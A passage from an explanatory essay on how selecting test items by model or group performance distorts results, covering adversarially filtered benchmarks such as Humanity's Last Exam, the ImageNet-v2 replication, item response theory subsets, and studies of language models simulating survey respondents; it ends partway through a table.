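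Shapiro and colleagues found a flaw in this method, however. Testers estimate ability from the total score on the same questions they are checking. If every question were unfairly hard for one group by the same amount, its members would have to know more to reach a given total. Testers would then match them with less knowledgeable members of the other group, and every question would look fair. Frederic Lord of ETS had conceded in 1980 that, when no question stands out, one could call the questions "all equally biased or, conceivably, equally unbiased". The method can pick out questions that behave differently from the rest of an exam, but testers need outside evidence, such as performance at work, to judge the exam as a whole.

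### What carries over to opinion items

Opinion questions have no correct answers, so the choice between unequal ability and a faulty item doesn't apply when groups answer them differently. But the gap can still come from something other than opinion. A phrase in an immigration question may put off Democrats who would accept the policy under another name, or a translator may have made a question sound harsher in Turkish than in English. A model that reproduces such a gap has matched people's reactions to the wording, which is a weaker achievement than matching their views.

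Researchers could in principle check for this as ETS did, by matching Democrats and Republicans who gave similar answers to a dozen other immigration questions and seeing whether the two groups still differed on the suspect item. This requires many items on one subject that all measure a single attitude. The item pools used with language models usually cover many subjects with a few questions on each, so researchers have nothing suitable to match on. Matching on *all* of a person's other answers would be worse, because it would treat views on guns and on religious education as measures of the same thing, which is the mistake Constantinople found in the masculinity scales.

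The Golden Rule selected questions separately within each subject area, and this feature carries over better to opinion surveys. The life insurance exam had 50 questions on general products in 18 main areas, and the rule could not remove any area, however large its racial difference. Someone choosing divisive opinion questions could protect the range of topics in the same way, but OpinionQA describes no such safeguard for its 500 contentious questions.

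Criterion keying is harder to transfer to language models because it depends on a check that can't be done on them. A psychologist could give Strong's engineer scale to new men and see which of them were engineers. The scale works because people's answers are correlated, so a man who shares some of an engineer's preferences probably shares others. A language model belongs to neither of the groups that supplied the key, so its score can't be checked against its true membership. Its answers may also not correlate in the way people's do. Santurkar and colleagues found that models that leaned liberal overall could still be closer to conservatives on religion. If a model answers 20 keyed items as Republicans do, the correlations seen in people are weak evidence about how it will answer the other items in the pool.

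## Does benchmark curation for AI models have the same problem?

Benchmark curation largely has the same problem. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually with known correct answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Developers often select questions based on how models have answered them, then report how models answer the selected questions. Because both steps use models' answers, the selection is even closer to the result than when a researcher picks opinion questions by the gap between human groups.

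### Keeping the questions a model fails

Developers began doing this because models were becoming too good for the existing tests. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) reports that the organisers of SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, asked for submissions in 2019 and had to leave most of them out because the model BERT already did as well as a majority vote of human workers. Newer models soon mastered the eight tasks on which BERT had done badly. Easy questions also make a test inefficient, since detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

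One response is *adversarial filtering*, in which developers collect candidate questions and keep those that one or more models get wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), for example, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Its test set contains only verified examples that a model got wrong.

Bowman and Dahl object that this rewards models for being different from the filter model, whether or not they are better. Suppose model A answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a developer keeps the 200 it fails. Model B makes fewer mistakes than A, but only ones that A also makes. Model C makes more mistakes, but they are unrelated to A's:

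| Model | Correct on all 1,000 questions | Correct on the 200 that A fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 85% | 25% |
| C | 70% | 70% |

On the filtered test, the worst of the three models looks nearly three times as good as the best. Bowman and Dahl point out that a developer could exploit this by avoiding the filter model's training data. Filtering also tends to remove questions that need skills the filter model already has, so a new model could lack those skills without anyone noticing.

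In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) called absolute scores on such tests "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". If a model ever makes mistakes, someone can build a test on which it scores zero. The same is true of a careful person, who will sometimes have good reasons to disagree with the majority answer. Researchers had nevertheless cited results from *Adversarial NLI* without mentioning how its developers chose the examples. In 2020, for instance, Talmor and colleagues used them to claim that language models ignore negation.

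In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of filtering on four language benchmarks, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. Their algorithm trained many simple classifiers on the filter model's internal representations of the questions, dropped the questions that most classifiers got right, and repeated this on the rest. On the MNLI benchmark, where guessing would give about 33%, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

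When the filter was a version of the model being tested, that model usually fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. Phang and colleagues trained the filtering copy and the tested copy separately, so luck in individual answers can't explain this. Both copies came from the same original model and presumably shared its weaknesses. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. This may be partly harmless, because every model scores close to chance when only hard questions remain, and a few answers can then change the order.

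The filter was meant to select for difficulty, but it also tended to select questions on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each question in two of the benchmarks, and the stronger the filter model, the less those people agreed about the questions that survived. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether such questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. The scoring still counted only the majority's answer as correct.

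### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a prominent recent benchmark with a filter of this kind. It has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, from Biblical Hebrew to hummingbird anatomy. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 expert contributors and described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

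Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. A question advanced only if the models couldn't answer it or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met this standard, and human reviewers chose the final set from these.

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the resulting benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. The paper takes these scores as evidence of a marked gap between models and human experts, but acknowledges that they are low partly by design. It explains that they aren't zero because models answer inconsistently, and so sometimes get a question right after similar models, or even the same ones, failed it in the filter. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing each answer, it will fail nearly all the questions the first time and score about 5% on those the second time,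 without having improved. The paper therefore warns that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress".

The filter may also have distorted the paper's finding that models are badly overconfident. Models stated their confidence in each answer, and the paper reports calibration errors, the typical mismatch between confidence and accuracy, of 73% to 89% for those available before the exam's release. Suppose a model is 90% confident about each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, which is perfect calibration. A test made of only the 100 questions it missed would give it a calibration error of 90%, because it was 90% confident about each and got none right. The real effect was probably smaller, because a well-calibrated model would have been less confident about many of the exam's questions. Still, a filter that keeps the questions models get wrong will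 make almost any model look more overconfident than it is.

Scores have risen far more since then than noise could explain. GPT-5 reached 25.3% in the same paper. In August 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%, and the later Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, according to figures from Anthropic that the software company Vellum reproduces. Models released after the exam can't have served as its filters, so it is a fairer test of them, although they may share some weaknesses with earlier models from the same company. (Their developers have also had access to the public questions.)

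The models clearly improved, but the filter exaggerates how weak they were at the start. Fewer than one attempt in five produced a question that stumped the models, so the models of the time would presumably have scored much better on all the questions contributors tried.

### A noisy match in ImageNet

Selection can also mislead when nobody is trying to make a test harder. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to test image recognition. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNet-v2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it, which raised the question of whether the models had learned quirks of the original photographs.

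In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to how Recht's team had matched the two sets. Recht's team had wanted the new photographs to be as easy for people to recognise as the old ones. They showed each photograph to about ten people and recorded its *selection frequency*, the share who agreed that it matched its label. They then chose new photographs from Flickr so that each class had the same mix of selection frequencies as in ImageNet. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish photographs had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, so would four of the ten new ones.

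The frequencies were noisy because only ten people judged each photograph. ImageNet's developers had discarded photographs that people found hard to recognise, whereas the Flickr pool still contained many. An observed frequency of 0.75 was therefore more likely to be an overestimate for a Flickr photograph than for an ImageNet one. Campbell and Erlebacher found the same mistake, matching groups on a noisy measure, in the Head Start evaluations.

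Engstrom and colleagues explain it with coins. Suppose one pile contains only coins that always land heads, and another only fair coins. Someone tosses every coin ten times and matches coins from the two piles by their number of heads. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time, and only new tosses can distinguish it from a rigged one.

They also worked out the size of the effect in a simple model. If *n* people rate each photograph, the matched set behaves like a mixture in which a share

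*n* / (*n* + α + β)

of the photographs are as recognisable as ImageNet's, and the rest are like ordinary Flickr photographs. Here α and β describe how selection frequencies are spread in the Flickr pool. If both are 2, ten raters give a share of 71% and forty give 91%. The match gets better with more raters but never becomes exact.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new people rate each photograph, mixing the old and new sets together. In the original ratings, the new set had looked slightly easier, with an average selection frequency of 73% compared with 71% for ImageNet. In the new ratings, it was harder, at 80.7% compared with 85.2%. Both figures rose, probably because the second study screened its raters. They also found the same pattern in the original data, where matching with five raters per photograph instead of ten increased the drop in accuracy from 12 to 14 points.

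Finally, they estimated how much lower accuracy would be on the new set if its photographs really were as recognisable as ImageNet's:

| Correction | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
| Reweight the new set using the 40 new ratings | 5.7 points |
| Also estimate the remaining bias by leaving out one rater at a time | 4.6 points |
| Instead, fit a statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 points |

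The last estimate has a margin of 1.5 points either way. The true remainder could be smaller, because the statistical model behind the estimate doesn't account for some raters being stricter than others. On this estimate, noise in a measurement meant to make the comparison fair accounted for about 70% of the image models' apparent failure.

The correction also weakened a second conclusion. Recht's team had found that each point gained on ImageNet came with about 1.13 points on the new set, which suggested that progress on ImageNet was real. The corrected figure was 1.01, plus or minus 0.09, which still suggests real progress but no longer shows larger gains on the new photographs than on the old ones.

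### Questions that separate models

Some researchers choose questions because models disagree on them, which is closer to selecting divisive opinion items than adversarial filtering is. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues did this with their simulated social networks. In a 2025 stress test of model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave, researchers kept scenarios on which models diverged. This is a sensible way to look for vague or contradictory rules. But we can't infer how common problems are in ordinary use from their share among such scenarios, and the method misses mistakes that every model makes in the same way.

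With factual questions, researchers can select those that strong models answer correctly and weak ones don't, which is a more specific criterion than disagreement. The discrimination index measured this for exam candidates. Two papers from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) use more elaborate versions of this index for language models.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, collected the answers of 12 models to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. They used *item response theory*, which estimates an ability for each model and a curve for each question. The chance that a model of ability θ answers correctly is

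*c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the chance of success by guessing and *d* is the highest chance that even the best model can reach. The value *a* is the question's discriminability, or how sharply the chance of success rises around the difficulty level.

They then asked which questions would rank models as people do. Their standard was a combined ranking from two websites where people compare models' answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order:

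| Questions used | Agreement, weak models included | Agreement, strong models only |
|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 with the highest discriminability | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 with the most information | 0.69 | 0.90 |

"Information" here means Fisher information, which is high when a question's curve is steep at the ability of the models under test. The questions with the highest discriminability did much worse. They separate strong models from weak ones so well that every strong model gets them right, which left the strong models with almost identical scores. Opinion items can fail in the same way, since a question that sharply divides Democrats from Republicans may be useless for telling two kinds of Republican apart.

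The rise from 0.24 to 0.90 is impressive, but it concerns very few models. The values are consistent with a ranking of seven models, or 21 pairs, in which the full set of questions ordered 13 pairs as people did and the selected thousand ordered 20. A random order would do that well only about once in 720 tries, so the agreement isn't simply luck. However, Zhou and colleagues describe no test on models whose answers weren't used to choose the questions. They avoided the worst of Cureton's mistake because the human rankings came from a separate source, but the chosen questions may match human rankings better for these models than for new ones.

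Wang, Wu and colleagues did hold models back in *MetaEval*. Using 213 models' answers to five benchmarks, they estimated each question's properties from 80% of the models and tested the results on the other 20%. Their method assumes that a model either "knows" an answer or doesn't, and defines discrimination as how much more plausible the correct answer seems to a model that knows it than to one that doesn't.

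When questions were sorted into five groups by discrimination, the group with the highest discrimination ranked models much as the full benchmark did, with an average correlation of 0.90. For the group with the lowest, the correlation was weakly negative on some benchmarks.

### Predicting a score or replacing it

A small set of selected questions can serve as a sample from which to predict the score on the whole pool, or its average can become the result. Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions. Every model gets 95% of the first 800 right, while a strong model gets 70% of the other 200 right and a weak one gets 30%. A researcher who tests the models only on those 200 and reports the average will find a difference of 40 points. A researcher who knows about the other 800 can calculate

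0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

for the strong model and 82% for the weak one, a difference of 8 points. Both used the same 200 questions, but only the second has estimated how the models would do on the full benchmark.

Wang and colleagues mainly do the second. They group questions with similar properties and pick one from each group, so their subset includes many kinds of questions as well as the most discriminating ones. They use a model's answers to this subset to estimate its abilities, predict its answers to the remaining questions, and combine the prediction with the observed score. At the largest subset sizes, the estimates were off by an average of 2.3 points across the five benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, 300 were enough to get within 1.2 points. These figures may be optimistic for a new kind of model, since a random split of 213 models could easily put closely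 related models on both sides.

The same paper also shows that selection can change the result. Wang and colleagues recalculated each model's accuracy with more weight on the more discriminating questions. On MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the top six models kept their places. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, all of the top ten moved, two of them by five places. The weighted ranking might be more useful, but nobody should present it as a way to estimate the original ranking with less testing.

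Humanity's Last Exam, Adversarial NLI and OpinionQA's steering test all report averages over selected questions. To convert these averages into scores for the original pools, someone would have to run at least some models on the questions that the developers dropped. This would be easy for OpinionQA, whose other 998 questions are available.

### Where correct answers make a difference

In a factual benchmark, experts can check a selected question without looking at how any model answered it, which matters because the questions that models fail include many faulty ones. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, ranked first of the 11 benchmarks for information but second to last for *d*, the highest chance of success. They think that low values often reflect vague or badly designed questions. Experts can correct or remove such questions, but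 they can't check an opinion question in the same way because it has no answer key.

Human disagreement also has a different role in a benchmark, where it can mean that the official answer is wrong, than in an opinion test, where it is the reference data. Phang and colleagues suggest that when people disagree about a benchmark question, researchers should collect more human answers and test whether models can predict their distribution. An alignment score measures much the same thing, so those questions would in effect become an opinion test.

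Adversarial filtering selects items that models get wrong, so it directly lowers the scores of the models used for filtering and can make an unchanged model appear to improve. Selecting opinion items by group gap has neither effect as long as the model takes the same survey before and after.

Dropping easy items is also less risky in a benchmark. Once every model reliably answers a factual question correctly, asking it again rarely reveals much. But when two human groups agree on an answer, a model's answer can still be far from theirs.

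## What does a test made only of divisive items fail to see?

A model can give different answers for two groups that actually answer a question the same way. A test made only of divisive items can't detect this error because it leaves out the questions on which the groups agree. The test can even reward a model for treating every question as a party dispute, since the model will be roughly right about the questions that do divide the parties.

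### How an invented difference escapes notice

Suppose a pool has 100 yes/no items. On ten of them, 75% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats say yes. On the other ninety, 53% of Republicans and 47% of Democrats do. A researcher steers two models to answer like Republicans. Before steering, both models say yes half the time on every item. Steering raises the fixed-step model's share of yes answers by 25 percentage points on every item. It moves the proportional model's share 70% of the way to the Republican share on each item.

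| Items scored | Alignment shift, fixed-step model | Alignment shift, proportional model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten divisive items | +0.250 | +0.175 |
| Other ninety items | −0.190 | +0.021 |
| Whole pool | −0.146 | +0.036 |

The fixed-step model matches Republicans perfectly on the divisive items and looks like the better of the two. Over the whole pool, however, steering makes it a much worse match, because it shifts the model's answers by 25 points even on items where Republicans are only 3 points from its unsteered answers.

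If a model starts *d* points from a group and moves *m* points in the group's direction, its score rises whenever *m* is less than 2*d*. That limit is 50 points on the divisive items and 6 points on the others.

Some exaggeration does show up on divisive items. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, asked models from around 2023 and 2024 where the American parties stand on ten issues from a long-running election survey. The models exaggerated the parties' positions, compared both with what party members said about themselves and with where human respondents placed the parties. To describe this, Jeoung and colleagues borrowed a formula from research on human stereotypes:

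believed average = group's average + γ × (group's average − other group's average)

If γ is the same for both groups, the believed gap is 1 + 2γ times the true one. The error therefore grows with the true gap and is zero when the groups agree. Divisive items are the best place to look for this kind of exaggeration, but a test made only of them can't detect false differences that a model produces on items where the groups agree.

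### Differences that people don't have

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared real and simulated survey answers without limiting the questions to those on which groups differ. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries in their data. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models the demographic profiles of real respondents and asked how each person would answer. They then calculated how much of the variation in answers was explained by group membership, separately for real and simulated people.

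Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Across seven political categories, the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24%. A researcher selecting politically divisive questions would probably drop this one and so miss the exaggeration. The models also exaggerated political differences on a question about gender roles, where political views explained about 10% of the variation in real answers and 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

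Chen and colleagues also counted false splits, where real groups differed by at most 10 points but simulated groups differed by at least 25. In the World Values Survey, 28% of comparisons were false splits for Sonnet 4.6, and the worst models reached 41%. For example, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, while Sonnet's simulated people differed by 74 points.

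Small samples inflate some of these numbers. The figures for real people come from the full surveys, but Chen and colleagues simulated only about 100 people per question. Even if political category were unrelated to people's answers, seven categories would explain about 6% of the variation among 100 people on average. That is far below 67%, so this inflation is too small to explain the result about banks.

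The distance between the highest and lowest group is more vulnerable to chance. If each of the seven categories had 14 people, answers were evenly split overall and the groups did not really differ, that distance would still average about 36 points. Chen and colleagues report that models inflated such distances by a median factor of 1.3 to 4.7, depending on the model and survey, and chance could explain much of that inflation. Chance probably also produced some of the false splits. With 90 people in three equal education groups and no real differences, a distance of 25 points or more would occur about one time in eight, and more often with more groups. Chance can't explain the 74-point split, which has a 95% interval of 60 to 86 points.

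### Exaggerated between parties, flattened within them

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, provide a firmer benchmark, because they ran the same calculations on two separate samples of real people. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to three American surveys. They tested Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 on all three surveys and GPT-6.1 Sol on one. These are their results as multiples of the human value:

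| Quantity | Simulated people | Second sample of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.4 to 2.2 | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| Spread of answers within each party | 0.41 to 0.91 | 1.00 to 1.04 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 2.5 to 7.6 | 1.01 to 1.20 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.6 to 4.6 | 0.98 to 1.08 |

The models exaggerated the difference between the parties and understated the differences among members of each party. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most recent closed model in the study, was the most extreme on every row.

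Both faults raise the share of variance that party explains. GPT-6.1 Sol multiplied the party gap by 2.23 and the spread within parties by 0.41, and variance scales with the square of each number. If party explains 10% of the variance among people, the part due to party becomes 0.10 × 2.23², or 0.50, and the rest becomes 0.90 × 0.41², or 0.15. Party then explains 0.50/0.65, or 77%, of the variance. That is 7.7 times the original share, close to the 7.6-fold increase that Bang and colleagues found.

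A model could also raise this share from 10% to 31% by getting the gap right but halving the spread within each party. So Chen and colleagues' 67% shows that the models tied opinions about banks far too closely to politics, but it doesn't show how much of the problem came from exaggerating the gap.

### Evidence that models shrink differences

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested eleven open models on an American survey about economic inequality, from the polls behind OpinionQA, and on another about national identity. Each model received a respondent's demographic profile and eight of that person's earlier answers, then predicted the answer to a further question. In both surveys, the median model's differences between groups were about a fifth as large as those among the human respondents (a ratio of 0.21). For example, Black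 respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than White respondents to think the federal government need not make economic inequality a priority, but seven of the eleven models predicted a gap of at most 5 points.

Wang and colleagues kept a pair of groups on a question only if the gap between the groups' human answers was at least 5 points and its 95% interval excluded zero. This rule left 1,281 pairs in the inequality survey and 1,268 in the other survey. It also removed every case in which the groups agree, so the ratio they report doesn't measure whether a model produces differences between groups that have none.

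The same human answers decided which pairs to keep and then served as the denominator of the ratio, so even a perfect model would score below 1. By the shrinkage formula from the section on regression to the mean, its ratio would be about equal to the reliability of the gaps. Here is that ratio for evenly split yes/no items, for two assumptions about how much true gaps vary:

| People in each group | Ratio for a perfect model if true gaps have a standard deviation of 6 points | Ratio if it is 12 points |
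|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 250 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Wang and colleagues required at least 30 answers per group. The winner's curse alone could therefore produce a ratio of 0.21, but only if nearly all the pairs involved tiny groups and true gaps were usually small. That is unlikely, because two groups of 30 would need an observed gap of about 25 points to pass the filter.

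Other results in the paper also count against this explanation. Every model was compared with the same human gaps, and Gemma 4 31B had a ratio of 0.85 in the inequality survey. If a perfect model would score 0.21, Gemma would have to have exaggerated the true differences fourfold. The median model also reproduced 0.63 of the differences between religious groups on questions about personal circumstances, such as savings and debts, but none of their differences on questions about attitudes. Sampling error should be similar for both kinds of question, since the groups are the same size.

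Wang and colleagues also fitted an ordinary statistical model to the survey, and its ratios were 0.74 and 0.55. These ratios don't isolate what remains after the winner's curse, because the model picked up some of the same chance differences. It never used a person's own answer to predict that answer, but it learned from other members of the same groups, whose answers also went into the human gap. Cross-fitting on two halves of the respondents would measure the curse directly. If a perfect model scored about 0.6, the median model's corrected ratio would be about 0.35, which is still heavy flattening.

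### Why the studies disagree

The three studies differ in more than their choice of items:

| | Chen and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Includes questions on which groups agree | Party comparisons over all the chosen items | Only pairs with a clear human gap |
| What the model receives | Demographic profile | Demographic profile | Demographic profile and eight earlier answers |
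| Party or ideology in the profile | Yes, in the American survey | Yes | No |
| Answer recorded | One answer, or stated probabilities | One answer drawn for each item | The model's probability for every option |
| Main measure | Variance explained, and distance between the extreme groups | Party gap and variance explained | Size and direction of each gap |

The studies also used different models, but that can't be the whole explanation, because two of them included Llama 3.1 8B. Its differences were about a quarter as large as the human ones in Wang and colleagues' inequality survey, but it overstated the importance of demographics in Chen and colleagues' study.

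Whether a measure accounts for the direction of a difference probably matters. In Wang and colleagues' ratio, a model that gets a difference backwards receives a negative score. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income, and seven of the eleven models reversed the order. A large reversed gap lowers the average ratio but raises the share of variance that religion explains. It also looks large in a measure that uses only the distance between the extreme groups. Chen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of American comparisons and 72% of international ones, so some of what they call exaggeration would count as reversal in Wang and colleagues' study.

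The missing party label is another likely reason. Wang and colleagues gave models the profiles of randomly chosen strangers and found that group differences mostly followed the profile in the prompt. For example, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. When the median model received strangers' profiles, the gap in its answers was 51 points when grouped by the income in the prompt and 2 points when grouped by the respondent's actual income. If models rely this heavily on labels, adding party to the profile could easily produce large party gaps. A test of divisive items is poor at detecting this reliance, since a label is often enough to reproduce a well-known difference.

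How the studies recorded answers may matter less. Wang and colleagues warn that drawing one answer per person can make a common attitude look nearly unanimous, but Chen and colleagues also asked for probabilities and still found that the models tied answers too closely to demographics. None of the studies varied all these features together, so the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

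### Measuring flattening and caricature directly

An alignment score compares a model's version of a group with the real group, but doesn't compare the model's versions of different groups with one another. Chae and colleagues designed Cultural Divergence Preservation to make that second comparison. For each item, they average the answer distributions of all the countries and use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each country is from that average. They then average the results over countries and items. They calculate this figure for the model's answers and for people's answers, and divide the model's figure by the human one. A result below 100% indicates flattening, and one above 100% indicates caricature.

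Researchers altered real survey data to see whether ordinary distances would detect the same faults. Moving every country a fifth of the way toward the average left 62% of the human divergence on six World Values Survey items, but the resulting error was only 0.5% of the median error of the models they tested. Making all the countries identical produced an error of only 9.3% of that median. The models were so far from every country that erasing the differences between countries barely changed the distance. Exaggerating those differences by half raised the divergence to 254% of the human level and produced an error of 3.9% of the median.

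A prompt can therefore bring a model's answers close to human answers while losing much of the difference between countries. Chae and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on four open models, using the six values items and a personality test. The most detailed prompts, which listed dozens of personal attributes, had the lowest divergence from the human answers in six of eight comparisons. But they preserved only 14% to 59% of the differences between countries, perhaps partly because they drew the attributes from the same list for every country. Prompts that named only the country exaggerated those differences, producing 184% to 501% of the divergence found among humans.

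The distortions look larger in these percentages than they would if measured as gaps, because divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap when differences are small. Moving countries a fifth of the way to the average shrinks the gaps to 80% of their original size, and 0.8² is 64%, close to the 62% that Chae and colleagues found. By that rough conversion, the country-only prompts increased gaps to about 1.4 to 2.2 times their real size, and the detailed prompts reduced them to between 37% and 77%.

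The measure also depends on the item set because its denominator is the human divergence, which was 0.0219 for the six values items and 0.0047 for the 50 personality items. A model with a divergence of 0.01 on both sets would score 46% on values, which looks like flattening, and 214% on personality, which looks like caricature. Choosing divisive items raises the human divergence and so pushes the result toward flattening. Chae and colleagues therefore require researchers to recalculate the human baseline whenever the items change. The new ratio is then correct for the new items but not comparable with the old one, and it still can't detect reversed differences.

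### From the selected items to the rest

A model that neither exaggerates nor flattens the differences between groups on a test's items might still do either on other items. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether a few cultural traits predict the rest, using data for 65 countries on Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism and uncertainty avoidance. They clustered the countries by all six dimensions, then by every smaller combination, and measured how well the clusters agreed. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score of about 0 means the agreement is no better than chance.

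Agreement was close to chance with few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with more, both for people's answers and for models' answers when they responded as the countries. The figures above 0.8 are high partly because five of the six dimensions contain most of the information in all six. The result for models has another weakness, which is that Khan and colleagues divided the countries among five models, so two countries could end up in the same cluster because the same model had answered for both.

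Countries that resemble each other on one dimension often differ on another. If a narrow test finds that a model matches Mexicans on one dimension, the model may match several other nationalities equally well on it, and the test can't show which of them the model would resemble on other dimensions.

Wang and colleagues' results show that a finding may not transfer even between sets of divisive items. Among differences of at least 20 points, the median model reproduced 92% of those in people's circumstances and 34% of those in attitudes. Selection by gap would favour the kind of question on which the models did well. Circumstances were the subject of 15 of the 63 questions in the inequality survey, or 24%, but supplied 37% of the pairs that passed the filter. (The authors made this split after exploring the data, so it needs repeating on another survey.)

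A model can also be accurate about differences between countries but inaccurate about changes within them. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. When the prompt named only a country, the models placed it 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position on average. These placements are fairly accurate, since a typical country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

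They then named survey years going back to about 1999. For ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models captured a median of 45% to 68% of the change. Every model overstated the change in the four countries that had barely moved. Six countries had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases.

Regression to the mean may explain a little of this, because Daryani and colleagues used the same survey results to choose the steady and stable countries and to judge the models. But national samples in this survey usually exceed 1,000 people, so sampling error in a country's position is small. A model that accurately shows how Germans and Turks differ today may not show how Turkish opinion has moved since 2000.

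### How many observations are there?

If 20 divisive items are all about immigration, they give a researcher far fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence. A model might follow steering unusually well on immigration because its training data contained many arguments about it, which would raise the shift on all 20 items.

Suppose *r* is the share of the variation in shifts that comes from differences between topics. If a test has *n* items, with *m* on each topic, the average shift is about as precise as if it came from

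*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent items. For an *r* of 0.3, chosen for illustration, this gives:

| Items | Topics | Equivalent number of independent items |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.3 |

Adding 80 more immigration questions hardly helps a researcher who wants to know about opinions in general. Someone who treated the 20 immigration items as independent would also report a standard error that is too small by a factor of 2.6. This problem doesn't arise for a claim about immigration alone, because the topic is fixed.

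Selecting items by group gap tends to worsen this problem. If the parties disagree most about abortion, guns and immigration, a list of the most divisive items will contain many questions on those subjects and few on others. The simulated people in Bang and colleagues' study also gave overly correlated answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care. That correlation is across people, unlike the *r* in the formula, but it suggests that a model may apply one rule about party to many topics. If so, a test covering 20 topics would provide less evidence about the model than 20 independent topics would.

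An average over separate items cannot detect these excess correlations. Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers so that each party had the right distribution on each item, which would give a nearly perfect alignment score. Gemma's answers on unrelated issues were still about twice as correlated as people's.

Comparisons between groups overlap as well. Five income groups make ten pairs, but four of the differences determine the other six. Wang and colleagues' 1,281 pairs come from 63 questions on one topic, answered by the same 1,000 people. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling the respondents, which shows how the results might change with other people but not with other questions. The survey on national identity found a similar ratio, which is better evidence that the flattening is general than the number of pairs in either survey, but the two surveys cover only two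 topics.

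## What do these effects look like in two published studies?

Two studies from autumn 2026 compared models' answers before and after training, and both used very divisive items. One scored its models on a single question, while the other used hundreds, all chosen because two groups took opposite sides on them.

### One question about God

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele asked three models a World Values Survey question about how important God is in a person's life, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). They chose it partly because its answers varied more between countries than those to the other questions they considered. The average answer is 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. They passed over questions about abortion and homosexuality, which also divide countries, because models might refuse to answer them.

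Czolgowski and Iyasele tested Google's Gemma 3, the Polish model Bielik and Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model answered 100 times as each of 63 personas, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which this round of the survey did not cover. They then measured the Wasserstein distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each model's answers and those of real people who fit the description.

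No model did best on its home country. The table gives the average distances, with two yardsticks for comparison. The first is the smallest distance that a model could reach by always giving the same answer, and the second is the distance for a model that picks numbers at random:

| Country | Bielik | Gemma | Qwen | Best single answer | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
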